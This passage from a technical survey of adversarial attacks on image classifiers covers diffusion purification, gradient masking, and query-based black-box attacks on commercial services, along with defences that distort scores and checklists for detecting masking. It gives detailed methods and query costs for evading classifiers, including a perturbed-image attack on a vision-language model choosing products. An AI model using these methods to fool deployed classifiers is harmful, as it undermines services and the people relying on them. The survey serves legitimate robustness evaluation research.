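Black-box attacks, the usual check for masking, were weak against DiffPure. In the DiffAttack experiments, its accuracy was 89.02% without an attack, 83.37% under SPSA and 82.81% under Square Attack. The purifier's randomness adds noise to comparisons between outputs, much as the random choice of model did for Boytsov and colleagues. An evaluator who tested for masking by checking whether black-box attacks beat white-box ones would have found nothing wrong with the adjoint result.

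### Where the exact gradient fails too

Du and colleagues also attacked an older purifier by Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, which uses an energy-based model. This model assigns each image an energy U, low for natural-looking images, and the purifier moves the image downhill for 1,500 noisy steps:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (η²/2) ∇U(xₖ) + η zₖ

The derivative of one step is 1 − (η²/2)H, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of U. The original network uses piecewise linear activation functions, so H is zero almost everywhere. The derivative of each step is therefore 1, and the exact gradient equals BPDA's. The purifier kept 53.5% accuracy under this attack.

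Like the staircase from the theory section, ∇U is constant within small regions and jumps between them, and backpropagation misses the jumps. Du and colleagues trained a version of the model with smooth activation functions, whose second derivatives are informative. This version kept 49.8% accuracy under BPDA and 6.1% under the exact gradient. The 6.1% applies only to the smooth version, but an attacker could presumably break the original by using smooth activations in the backward pass alone.

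### One attempt or many

As with other randomised defences, a purifier's measured robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator counts successes. Suppose a purifier fails on an attacked image 10% of the time. An attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If the defender averages the outputs of 50 purifications, the attack almost never succeeds. Robust accuracy on this image would therefore be 90% with a single submission, 35% with ten, and nearly 100% with averaging.

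An attack that stops at the first error gets another chance to fool the purifier by luck at every step, even if nobody intended this. Du and colleagues found that the loss at the first error was much lower than later in the attack, so many of the images that produced a first error had fooled the purifier by luck. Stopping at the first error may also explain why AutoAttack did poorly in Lee and Kim's tests. AutoAttack's main component did about as well as PGD when Du and colleagues ran it on exact gradients and kept the image with the highest loss.

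*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing each image once understates the risk when an attacker can resubmit it. It also criticises EOT, which averages gradients over purifications. Suppose a brighter pixel raises the loss for half of the purifications and a darker one raises it for the other half. The average gradient is zero, even though brightening the pixel would help to break half of the runs. The *DiffHammer* attack concentrates on the purifications that are already vulnerable, and the paper reports good results within 10 to 30 iterations. This approach is strong if the attacker needs only one success, but if the defender averages many purifications, the attacker has to move the average, which EOT targets.

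Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attribute the high early scores to both inaccurate gradients and tests that purified each image only once. They also argue that an attack through the whole system works mainly by misleading the diffusion model, which then produces an image of the wrong class by itself. If so, it is wrong to assume that purification returns an attacked image to the distribution of natural images it came from. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the right way to treat randomness is still in dispute.

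Using more EOT samples seems to account for little of the fall in DiffPure's results. Nie and colleagues, Lee and Kim, and Du and colleagues all used 20 samples, yet their results range from about 92% to 42%, depending mainly on which gradient they used. *ADBM* (2024) combined checkpointed gradients with a large number of samples and measured 45.83%, slightly above the 41.8% that Du and colleagues reached with exact gradients and 20 samples.

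### The defenders' replies

Nie and colleagues attributed much of DiffPure's robustness to the fresh noise added at each denoising step. Without it, robust accuracy under their attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. The difference is much smaller with exact gradients, for which *ADBM* reports 45.83% with fresh noise and 41.21% without it, both over 100 steps. The earlier gap was probably large because the adjoint method gave poor gradients when noise was added at each step. Using many steps also adds little robustness, since the sampler without fresh noise still had 41.41% robust accuracy when it removed all the noise in a single step. An attacker can backpropagate through the single-step version without any special technique.

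*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) still finds that randomness is the main source of whatever robustness these purifiers have. In its test, the attacker knows the purifier's random draws in advance, and the purifiers fail to remove the perturbation. The two findings are compatible because even the sampler without fresh noise starts by adding random noise to the image. A real attacker would not know the draws, so the test explains how the defence works but does not measure its security.

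These results suggested training the diffusion model specifically for purification. The same paper adds adversarial perturbations to the model's training, and ADBM trains a model to turn noisy attacked images back into clean ones. Lee and Kim instead purified each image eight times, with little noise at first and more later. This raised accuracy under their own attack from 46.84% to 55.82%, still about ten points below a good adversarially trained classifier of the same size. They attacked this longer defence through surrogate chains, so an attack using exact gradients might reduce accuracy below 55.82%.

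*TARO* (2026) tests its purifier against DiffBreak's low-frequency attack, which makes smooth changes that are hard to tell from natural image content. A version of DiffPure had 0.0% accuracy under this attack, while TARO's purifier was substantially more robust. The attack limits perceptual difference rather than the change per pixel, so the 0.0% does not contradict the 42% measured with a per-pixel limit of 8/255.

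Keeping the purifier secret may not help much either. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed attacks through one purifier with a short chain and tried them on others, including filters, JPEG compression and diffusion purifiers. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average at 4/255. The classifier behind the purifiers was always the same and the attacker knew its weights, which makes this easier than attacking an unknown system.

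### Full-resolution inputs

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues purified whole web pages instead of small photographs. Their target is a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and here chooses one of five products on a 960 by 540 pixel page. The diffusion model handles only 256 by 256 pixels, so they purified the page in overlapping tiles. Shrinking the input instead can destroy small print. On a test of reading text in photographs, shrinking lowered accuracy by 35.7 points, while tiling lowered it by 4.0.

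To make the model choose one wrong product, the attacker alters that product's photo by up to 64/255, a visible change eight times the usual limit. Lin and colleagues compared two kinds of attacker on 60 pages. One did not know the defence, and the other used checkpointing to compute exact gradients through the purifiers. "Divide-and-Conquer" adds extra noise where the model's attention is highest.

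| Defence | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| The same with more noise elsewhere | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| One noise level everywhere | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 39.6 | 12.1 |

The purifiers clearly outperform the simple transformations, even against an informed attacker, but how robust they are is less certain. The attack ran for 60 steps with two noise draws per step. On a subset of 20 pages, Lin and colleagues extended it to 180 steps and added a restart, and accuracy with one noise level everywhere fell from 95% to 80%. Using eight draws instead of two then made almost no difference, so the original attack was limited more by its number of steps than by its number of samples. Lin and colleagues therefore call their figures upper bounds. They also ran the longer attack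 on Divide-and-Conquer, where accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. They did not run it on the version with more noise, so that version's 80.8% is the least certain figure for a purifier in the table.

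## Services that answer only queries, and defences that distort the answers

An attacker needs the classifier's weights to compute exact gradients through a purifier. A company that runs a classifier behind an interface keeps the weights private and returns only labels or scores, and it often charges a fee and limits how fast customers can send images. The attacker must estimate gradients from these answers, and the number of queries matters as much as the success rate.

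### Attacks with full scores, one score or none

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 while limiting themselves to the access a customer would have. Their attacks were targeted, meaning they had to make the classifier give a particular wrong label, chosen at random for each image. The perturbation budget was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

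If the attacker sees the probabilities of all classes, the attack is PGD with an NES estimate in place of the gradient. Each estimate takes 50 queries, at 25 pairs of opposite points. An Inception v3 input has 268,203 values, so for a linear loss the estimate has a cosine of about 0.01 with the true gradient and matches about 50.4% of its signs. The attack still works because, as with SPSA, these errors mostly cancel over a few hundred steps.

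When a service returns only the top label and its score, the attacker gets no score for the chosen wrong class at the clean image. The attack therefore starts from a photograph of that class. It alternates between using NES to raise the class's score and reducing the allowed distance from the clean image as far as it can while keeping the class as the top label.

If the service returns only a label, the attack estimates a score by adding slight random noise to the image 50 times and measuring how often the service still returns the chosen label. Unlike the label, this share changes gradually as the image changes, so the attacker can estimate its gradient. A gradient estimate that needed 50 scores now takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 queries.

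| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | 6 minutes | $28 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | 28 minutes | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | 25 hours | $6,480 |

The prices are based on the $2.40 per 1,000 queries that Ilyas and colleagues quote for Clarifai, an image-recognition service, and exclude its 2,500 free queries. The times are based on the limit of 1,800 requests per minute that *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) quotes for Google. The label-only attack needed 54 times as many queries as the attack with one score, and the repeated noisy copies account for nearly all of the difference.

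*Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports means instead of medians. With full probabilities, the attack took a mean of 24,780 queries on ImageNet and 4,910 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet mean is more than twice the median in the later version, so a minority of images probably took far more queries than the rest. Ilyas and colleagues also made ten images that kept the wrong label in 95.7% of random rotations of up to 30 degrees. These took a mean of 3.78 million queries each, because the attack also had to average over the rotations.

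### Google Cloud Vision

Ilyas and colleagues then attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned up to ten labels with confidence scores that did not add up to 1. Google did not publish the full set of labels. The attack started from a photograph of a dog and ended with a picture that looked like a group of skiers but had "dog" as its top label, with a score of 91%. The perturbation budget was 0.1, twice that of the ImageNet experiments. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that this image took about 170 gradient steps and 20,000 queries.

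The 2017 version also describes an untargeted attack on a photograph of a rifle. The attack lowered the highest score among gun-related labels, because Ilyas and colleagues did not want to count a change between near-synonyms as a success.

Transfer attacks can need far fewer queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) computed adversarial images on 20 other networks and changed Cloud Vision's top label for 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 12/255. Some of these changes may be trivial, because any new top label counted as a success and the service often lists near-synonyms such as "skiing" and "ski". Making the service return a chosen label is much harder. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai in which only 18% of targeted examples transferred.

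### A gradient from labels alone

HopSkipJump, the attack of Chen and colleagues, gets much more out of each label by working at the border where the label changes. Away from the border, slightly noisy copies of an image all get the same label. At the border, about half of them fall on each side, and the noise patterns that lead to the wrong side point, on average, straight across it. The attack works as follows:

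1. Start from any misclassified image, and use a binary search on the line between it and the clean image to find the border.
2. Draw B random directions u of length 1, and query the model at x + δu for each.
3. Set φ to +1 if the model is wrong at that point and −1 if it is right, and estimate the gradient's direction as the average of φu.
4. Take a step in that direction, halving it until the new image is misclassified.
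5. Search for the border again, now closer to the clean image, and repeat.

A binary search never lands exactly on the border, so one side gets more of the points than the other. Subtracting the average of φ from each value reduces the resulting noise. B starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the number of steps.

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive how accurate this estimate is. For n queries at a flat border, its cosine with the true gradient is about

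1 / √(1 + π(d − 1)/(2n))

On CIFAR-10, 1,000 labels give a cosine of 0.41. Using 1,000 queries for two-sided score differences instead covers 500 directions and gives a cosine of 0.37. In this setting, a label at the border is therefore at least as informative as a score. A label-only attack needs its extra queries mostly to travel along the border from a distant starting point.

The table shows the median Euclidean distance between each clean image and its misclassified version on undefended networks. For scale, changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by 1.74 and an ImageNet image by 12.2.

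| Data and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, a chosen label | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
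| ImageNet, a chosen label | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump also works against a distilled network, despite its saturated softmax, because the labels still change at the border. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, the attack succeeded against a distilled digit classifier on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. Against the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, it succeeded on 11.0%, compared with 7.4% for a many-step gradient attack. Chen and colleagues suggest that a service could hinder such attacks by restricting queries near the border or by answering "unknown" when its confidence is low.

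### What prior knowledge saves

NES estimates each gradient from scratch. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) proved that this is close to the best an attacker can do without prior knowledge of the gradient. But gradients at successive steps of an attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good first guess at the next gradient. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can estimate one value for each square tile of pixels. Tiles of k by k pixels reduce the number of unknowns by a factor of k².

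The Bandits attack keeps a running estimate of the gradient and corrects it with each new pair of queries. On Inception v3, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, NES failed on 22.2% of images. Carrying the estimate over between steps reduced this to 11.6%, and adding tiles reduced it to 4.6%. On the images where NES succeeded, the mean number of queries fell from 1,735 to 1,214 and then to 703.

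The mean query count over each attack's own successes is misleading here. It makes Bandits without tiles look slightly slower than NES (1,781 queries against 1,735) because Bandits also succeeds on harder images, where NES runs out of queries.

### Text recognition

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (August 2026), Sun, Li and colleagues applied function-value estimates to DeepSeek-OCR, which transcribes images of pages and returns neither a label nor a score. They ran its published weights locally rather than attacking a deployed service, but they kept the steps a service would include, such as JPEG compression, and used only the output text.

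The attack measures the similarity between the new transcription a and the original one b:

ρ = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

M is the total length of the matching passages. The attack lowers ρ using Gaussian two-sided differences with four directions per step. It runs for 20 steps and uses at most 181 queries per page. An attack on a page counted as a success if ρ fell to 0.05 or below.

None of the nine pages in the formal pilot reached this threshold at a budget of 8/255. Attempts to make the model write a chosen text also failed. Sun and colleagues point out that the method uses the same number of queries per step whatever the image size, so its gradient estimate is worse for larger images. For a page of 1,024 by 1,024 colour pixels, four directions give a cosine of about 0.001 between the estimated and true gradients, even if the loss is linear. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about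 how robust the model is.

On a demonstration page outside the pilot, the model got stuck repeating itself. The transcription grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters, and its similarity to the original, ρ, fell to 0.057. Much of this drop came from the added length, since ρ could not have exceeded 0.44 even if the longer text had contained the whole original. Sun and colleagues had not yet tested random noise of the same size or measured how much the output varies between identical queries, so it is unclear whether the optimisation caused the failure or almost any small disturbance would have.

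### What an attack on a service can establish

A successful attack shows that someone could fool the version of the service they attacked with the number of queries they used. The skier picture proves this for Cloud Vision in late 2017, but one picture isn't enough to estimate a success rate. Researchers also can't infer from it how Google's current model behaves, because a company can replace the model, its labels or its preprocessing without notice. They can't rerun the old experiment unless the company keeps the old version available.

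A failed attack is even less informative, because under a tight query limit the measured robust accuracy is only a very loose upper bound on the true value. On the ImageNet network above, HopSkipJump's targeted attack had a median distance of 71.99 after 1,000 queries and 10.95 after 20,000. An evaluator who stopped at 1,000 would have thought the network far more robust than it is. An outsider also can't run a white-box attack for comparison, which is the usual way to find out whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. Tests on local models avoid these problems, though their results may not carry over to a service with unknown preprocessing.

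### Noise in the answers

Some defences try to spoil the attacker's estimate by answering slightly differently each time. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add Gaussian noise to every incoming image, a method known as RND. They found that the defence's strength depends on the ratio between the defender's noise and the attacker's sampling noise.

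A short calculation for a linear loss shows why. Let the defender's noise have width ν and the attacker's σ. The slope along a random direction u has variance |g|², where g is the gradient. The defender's noise adds an error with variance |g|²ν²/(2σ²) to each two-sided difference. To reach the same accuracy, the attacker needs

1 + ν²/(2σ²)

times as many directions. With ν = 0.01 and the σ = 0.001 that Ilyas and colleagues used for NES, this is 51 times as many. If the attacker raises σ to 0.01, it is only 1.5 times as many. The attacker can choose σ freely, within the limits that the shape of the loss sets, whereas more noise costs the defender accuracy. Qin and colleagues fine-tune the classifier on noisy images so that it tolerates more.

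Label-only attacks are more fragile in one respect, because they work close to the border, where even slight noise can flip the label (*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, 2021). Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that changing 5% of labels at random raised HopSkipJump's median distance on digits from 0.006 to 0.022 (Euclidean distance divided by √d). The noise mainly affects the binary search. If each answer is wrong 5% of the time, a 15-step search contains at least one error 54% of the time, and an early error leaves the attack far from the border. The gradient estimate is affected much less, needing only about 23% more queries.

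PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with a statistical one that also measures the noise, and then uses as many queries as that noise requires. The median distance between its adversarial examples and the original images stayed at 0.006 with 5% and 10% of labels changed. It also did as well against classifiers defended by dropout, added Gaussian noise, or random cropping and resizing as HopSkipJump did against the same classifiers without these defences. The randomness did increase the number of queries, which could reach a million at high noise levels.

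### Distortions that do not average out

The difference between random and fixed distortions is easiest to see by writing the reported loss as

reported value = f(x) + b(x) + noise

where b(x) is a fixed distortion and the noise averages to zero. If the attacker repeats a query K times and averages, the noise shrinks by a factor of √K, but b(x) stays the same. The estimated gradient converges to the gradient of f + b, however many queries the attacker sends. (For a linear loss, sending K new directions is a better use of the queries than repeating one direction K times, because it also reduces the sampling error.)

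Wider sampling can get past a small fixed distortion. If the distortion b never exceeds ε in size, it changes a two-sided difference over a distance h by at most ε/h. It can therefore reverse the slope between nearby points, but it cannot hide a large fall in the loss between distant ones. The ripples in the theory section act in the same way.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, compared several such defences in October 2026 and proposed a new one. Two of the older defences change the scores but hardly ever the label:

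- AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) recomputes the scores so that the reported loss follows the true loss overall but slopes the wrong way over short stretches. The version they tested adds a sine wave.
- RLS (random logit scaling) multiplies all logits by a random factor between 0.5 and 10, so two answers differ mostly because their factors differ.

An attacker may be able to remove the randomness of RLS without averaging. The logarithm of the ratio of two reported probabilities equals the random factor times the difference between the two logits, so dividing one such logarithm by another from the same answer cancels the factor. This requires three probabilities reported to enough digits. The attacker can then use a loss that does not depend on the overall scale of the logits, like the one that broke the hidden-space defence. Javeri and colleagues did not test this.

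### The Gradient Confusion Defense

Their own method, the Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), is deterministic. Let ŷ be the classifier's true probabilities and f the gap between the top two. GCD returns altered probabilities ỹ, whose top two have the gap f̃, and aims to solve

minimise over ỹ: ∇f(x) · ∇f̃(x), subject to |ŷ − ỹ|₁ ≤ ξ

The altered values must also be valid probabilities and keep the same top label. Their absolute changes must sum to at most ξ, which was 0.5 in the experiments. If the product is negative, an attacker who lowers the reported gap raises the true one.

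GCD cannot solve this problem directly, because ∇f̃ depends on how ỹ will change when the image changes. It therefore treats the altered logits as changing with the image exactly as the true ones do. This approximation is doubtful, because two functions can have similar values but very different slopes. GCD then computes the direction that would oppose the true gradient and selects probabilities that match that direction as closely as possible. On ImageNet it changes only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities before rescaling them. If the top label has changed, GCD restores it by swapping the probabilities of the original and new top labels.

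Javeri and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The one about gradient estimation assumes that f and f̃ are Lipschitz and never differ by more than a small amount. It considers a defence that answers each query truthfully with probability p and with altered scores otherwise. After T steps with a suitable step size and smoothing width,

p · average of |∇f_σ|² + (1 − p) · average of ∇f_σ · ∇f̃_σ ≤ C/√T

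where C depends on the dimension and the two functions. If the product is negative, the true gradient can stay large for longer without violating the bound. Javeri and colleagues conclude that the defence provably slows the attack, and that p should be close to zero. But this is an upper bound, and a looser upper bound does not prove that an attack takes longer. GCD itself uses p = 0, which removes the true gradient's own term altogether. If the product is then positive, the bound works in the attacker's favour, because it forces the product towards zero as T grows.

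The other theorem concerns random search and assumes that both gradients change at a bounded rate. If the angle between them is θ, a comparison between two nearby images has the wrong sign with probability at least θ/π, minus a correction that grows with the step size and the dimension. This bound applies to tiny steps, but Square Attack takes large ones.

The mean angles measured on ten ImageNet images ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, and the overall mean on ten CIFAR-10 images was about 25 to 28 degrees. All of these are below 90 degrees, so the dot product is positive on average, which does not fit the idea of a reversed gradient. If the loss is linear, a step along a gradient that is 27 degrees off still gains 89% as much as an exact step.

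Even so, the attacks did much worse. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with at most 1,000 queries. Bandits, Square Attack and SignAttack (which estimates only the gradient's signs) had a perturbation budget of 0.05, while BruSLeAttack changes a small number of pixels by any amount.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | Bandits | Square Attack | SignAttack | BruSLeAttack |
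|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.0 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 79.8 |
| RND, ν = 0.01 | 1.0 | 41.5 | 80.5 | 66.5 | 82.9 |
| RLS | 0.0 | 25.1 | 47.3 | 21.1 | 51.8 |
| AAA | 0.1 | 38.1 | 43.4 | 32.1 | 66.8 |
| GCD | 0.0 | 28.1 | 30.7 | 14.5 | 38.6 |

The RND row agrees with the calculation above. RND hinders Square Attack and BruSLeAttack least, and both make changes much larger than the defender's noise. The rows for AAA and GCD suggest that something other than the angle protects the model. AAA's mean angle settled at only 8 to 10 degrees, but AAA still more than halved the success of Square Attack. Against GCD, the successful runs of Square Attack took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without a defence. Since the limit was 1,000 queries, the search nearly always either succeeded almost at once or stalled. The reported loss therefore seems to have trapped the search rather than slowed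 it.

GCD also distorts the scores heavily. On ImageNet the absolute changes added up to 0.58 on average and 1.25 at most, out of a possible 2. The average exceeds the limit of 0.5, perhaps because GCD rescales the probabilities and corrects the label after solving the optimisation problem. The gap f lies between 0 and 1, so a change of this size is hardly the small difference that the theorem assumes, and it may be too large for wider sampling to overcome.

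### Tests with adaptive attacks

Javeri and colleagues ran two adaptive versions of Square Attack against a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on 1,000 ImageNet images. One used EOT, averaging ten answers to each query. The other used PendulumAttack, which reverses the search direction when progress stalls so it can escape the false valleys that a defence creates.

| Defence | EOT | PendulumAttack |
|---|---|---|
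| AAA | 21.9 | 40.5 |
| RLS | 36.2 | 23.6 |
| GCD | 24.0 | 30.1 |

They take the higher figure in each row and conclude that GCD is the most robust of the three. But in their main experiment, which limited the change to each pixel value, ordinary Square Attack had already broken 33.8% of images against GCD on the same network. If the adaptive tests used the same limit, which seems likely, both adaptive attacks were weaker than the attack they were meant to improve. GCD's worst result would then be 33.8%, and its lead over RLS would be within the margin of error of about 3 points.

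EOT was a poor choice against GCD because it works by averaging out randomness, and GCD has none. A better adaptive attack would use what GCD leaves unchanged.

### Higher query cost or lower vulnerability

GCD never changes the top label, so every adversarial example for the original classifier also fools the defended one, at the same distance from the clean image. In the terms of Uesato and colleagues, GCD leaves the adversarial risk unchanged and increases only the obscurity. RLS also preserves every label, and AAA preserves nearly all of them.

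HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, would get exactly the same answers from a model with GCD as from one without it. On an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet, Chen and colleagues used it to find adversarial examples within 8/255 of the original for about 70% of images, using 1,000 queries. That is more than twice Square Attack's success rate against GCD, and HopSkipJump used the same number of queries and a smaller perturbation budget. The two networks differ, but neither had adversarial training, so a label-only attack would probably have been the strongest in the comparison. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median perturbation after 1,000 queries was 0.057, so it would break slightly fewer than half the images at a budget of 0.05.

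A transfer attack needs the service only to check whether an image fools the classifier, and the label is enough for that. An attacker with the weights can ignore the altered scores and run PGD directly on the classifier. Javeri and colleagues defended standard pretrained ImageNet networks, whose weights anyone can download.

Raising the number of queries an attack needs still has some value if a service charges for queries, limits them or looks for long runs of similar images. The limit of 1,000 queries in these experiments is a weak deterrent, since Clarifai's first 2,500 were free in 2018. A service worried about score-based attacks could also return only labels, which would give attackers strictly less information than GCD does, because GCD returns the true label together with the altered scores. The reason to prefer GCD is that honest customers still get scores, but how useful those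 scores are depends on whether customers can tolerate changes this large.

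## Audits of many defences and of the tests for masking

In the tests of GCD, the adaptive attacks probably did worse than an ordinary one, a sign that they were failing. Researchers have proposed several general signs of such failure, and have re-tested many defences to find out how often published evaluations go wrong.

### Five warning signs

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masking. None of them could occur if every attack worked as well as possible.

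1. A one-step attack beats a many-step attack, which searches the same region more thoroughly.
2. A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although an attacker who has the weights can also run any black-box attack.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. Such an attacker could turn every image into the same grey square.
4. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
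5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate, although it allows every change that the smaller budget allows.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turned this experience into general guidance. It recommends that evaluators run both gradient-free and white-box attacks, and suspect masking if the gradient-free attack does better, because that should rarely happen. It also warns against running standard attacks with default settings, which researchers tuned on earlier defences. Instead, it recommends asking why the new defence might stop existing attacks and designing an attack based on the answer.

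Random sampling is the crudest of these checks. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have only a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A million random samples would have the same chance of finding adversarial examples that fill a billionth of the allowed region.

A sign of masking almost certainly means that some attack is failing, but finding no signs is much weaker evidence that the attacks work. Most signs appear only when one attack finds adversarial examples that another missed, so they do not appear if both attacks miss the same ones.

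On CIFAR-10, Gomes judged six of the tested models to be masking their gradients. At 8/255, SPSA reduced the accuracy of these models by at most half a point more than PGD, the white-box attack. Only Adversarial Interpolation kept any accuracy under an unlimited attack (4.0%). On three of the six, PGD overstated robustness by 11.5 to 34.5 points compared with AutoAttack. Feature Scatter, one of the three, kept 67.5% accuracy under PGD, 67.0% under SPSA and 39.0% under AutoAttack.

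A softer version of the fifth sign, an unusually small drop in accuracy as the budget grows, would have helped to detect masking in Feature Scatter. Doubling the budget to 16/255 lowered its accuracy under PGD by only 6 points, compared with 21.5 points for a network trained on PGD examples. This sign would not have helped with the gradient-clipped model, whose accuracy fell from 11.5% to 4.0% as the budget doubled, much as one would expect of a weak model without masking.

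Evaluators can also explain away a sign of masking. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked object detectors, which locate objects in a picture instead of labelling the whole picture. One was a spiking network, whose neurons communicate in on-off pulses. The attack aimed to lower the detector's total confidence, which should make detections disappear. Ten-step PGD removed 75.4% of the detections at a budget of 2/255 but only 29.0% at 8/255, and nearly all the surviving detections were wrong.

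Kang and Baek interpret this as a new kind of failure and reject masking as the explanation, partly because attacks transferred from other models had no effect. But attacks often fail to transfer between poorly matched models. The attack was also less successful at its own aim with a larger budget, which is the fifth sign of masking. A 100-step attack with an adaptive step size removed 89.0% of detections at 8/255, so much of the effect probably came from stopping the shorter attack too early.

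### A defence that passes the checklist

Designers of randomised defences began to use the five signs as a test. If none appeared, they concluded that their defence did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues had not proposed this use and had warned that the list might not cover every case.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in parametric noise injection (PNI). This defence adds fresh Gaussian noise to a network's weights, or to the outputs of its layers, every time the network runs:

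ṽ = v + α · η

Here v is a weight or output of a layer, η is noise with about the same spread as that layer's values, and α is a scale that the network learns during adversarial training. PNI's designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise and attacked them using ten-step PGD with five restarts. They then repeated the attack with EOT, averaging 25 gradients per step on ResNet-50 and five on DeiT-S, a vision transformer. The table gives accuracies in percent for perturbations of up to 4/255. The ResNet-50 networks classify images into 100 ImageNet classes, and the DeiT-S networks use all 1,000.

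| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no noise | 78.1 | 61.7 | 50.9 | – |
| ResNet-50, noise in weights | 82.0 | 71.2 | 60.6 | 44.5 |
| ResNet-50, noise in outputs | 82.1 | 67.3 | 55.1 | 42.6 |
| DeiT-S, no noise | 65.0 | 40.0 | 27.2 | – |
| DeiT-S, noise in weights | 68.8 | 47.1 | 31.1 | 25.9 |

The noise seems to add up to 10 points of robustness under plain PGD, but under EOT the noisy networks are less robust than those without noise. This reversal occurred in all 16 comparisons, which covered two budgets and several ways of sharing the noise scale. On ResNet-50, the noise lowered robust accuracy by 2.7 to 8.3 points, though it raised accuracy on clean images.

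PNI probably passes because it makes each gradient less accurate but not useless, and the five signs are suited to detecting gradients that fail completely. Each noisy gradient still points partly in the direction that increases the loss, so many steps work better than one, larger budgets help, and an unlimited attack can succeed. The noise also disturbs comparisons between outputs, which hinders black-box attacks.

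Popovic and colleagues rely on the designers' report that PNI passes the five checks and do not show all five on their own networks, which leaves a small gap in the argument. Their results do rule out one sign of masking, that one-step attacks beat iterative ones, because PGD beat FGSM every time. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist and say that the expanded checklist may still miss some cases.

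### When a weak SPSA result means little

Many evaluators run SPSA, find that it is weaker than PGD, and conclude that the model does not mask its gradients. This conclusion does not follow, and it was wrong for the hidden-space defence, which kept 42.1% accuracy under SPSA and 27.1% under PGD, but 0% under better attacks.

It also fails on the gradient-clipped model that Gomes tested. SPSA was weaker than PGD on that model, which AutoAttack broke completely, and also on a network trained with PGD examples, which shows no sign of masking. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from a weak SPSA result which of the two models is masking its gradients. A narrow win for SPSA is not informative either. On a network trained with PGD at 16/255, SPSA beat PGD by two points at 8/255, but the scores suggest samples of only 100 to 200 images, so the difference could easily be chance.

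An evaluator can judge how informative a weak SPSA result is by running SPSA with the same settings on an undefended network. With the 256 samples and 15 steps that Gomes used, SPSA left 12% accuracy on an undefended ResNet-18 trained for 20 epochs, while PGD left 0%. SPSA could therefore miss adversarial examples for about one image in eight even without masking.

Yadav and colleagues' study of kernel machines relies heavily on this inference, because its main finding is that kernel machines are more robust than ordinary neural networks, in some cases by 40 percentage points. Most of its SPSA estimates used only 16 directions, but an estimate would need about 3,300 to reach a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true gradient.

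The difference size is a problem as well as the number of directions. Yadav and colleagues set it to half the budget but capped it at 0.001, which is about a quarter of one grey level. At a budget of 8/255, the cap is a thirtieth of the distance the attack may move each pixel. SPSA therefore smoothed the loss over a very short range and could have revealed masking only if very fine ripples in the loss caused it. Uesato and colleagues had used a difference ten times as large.

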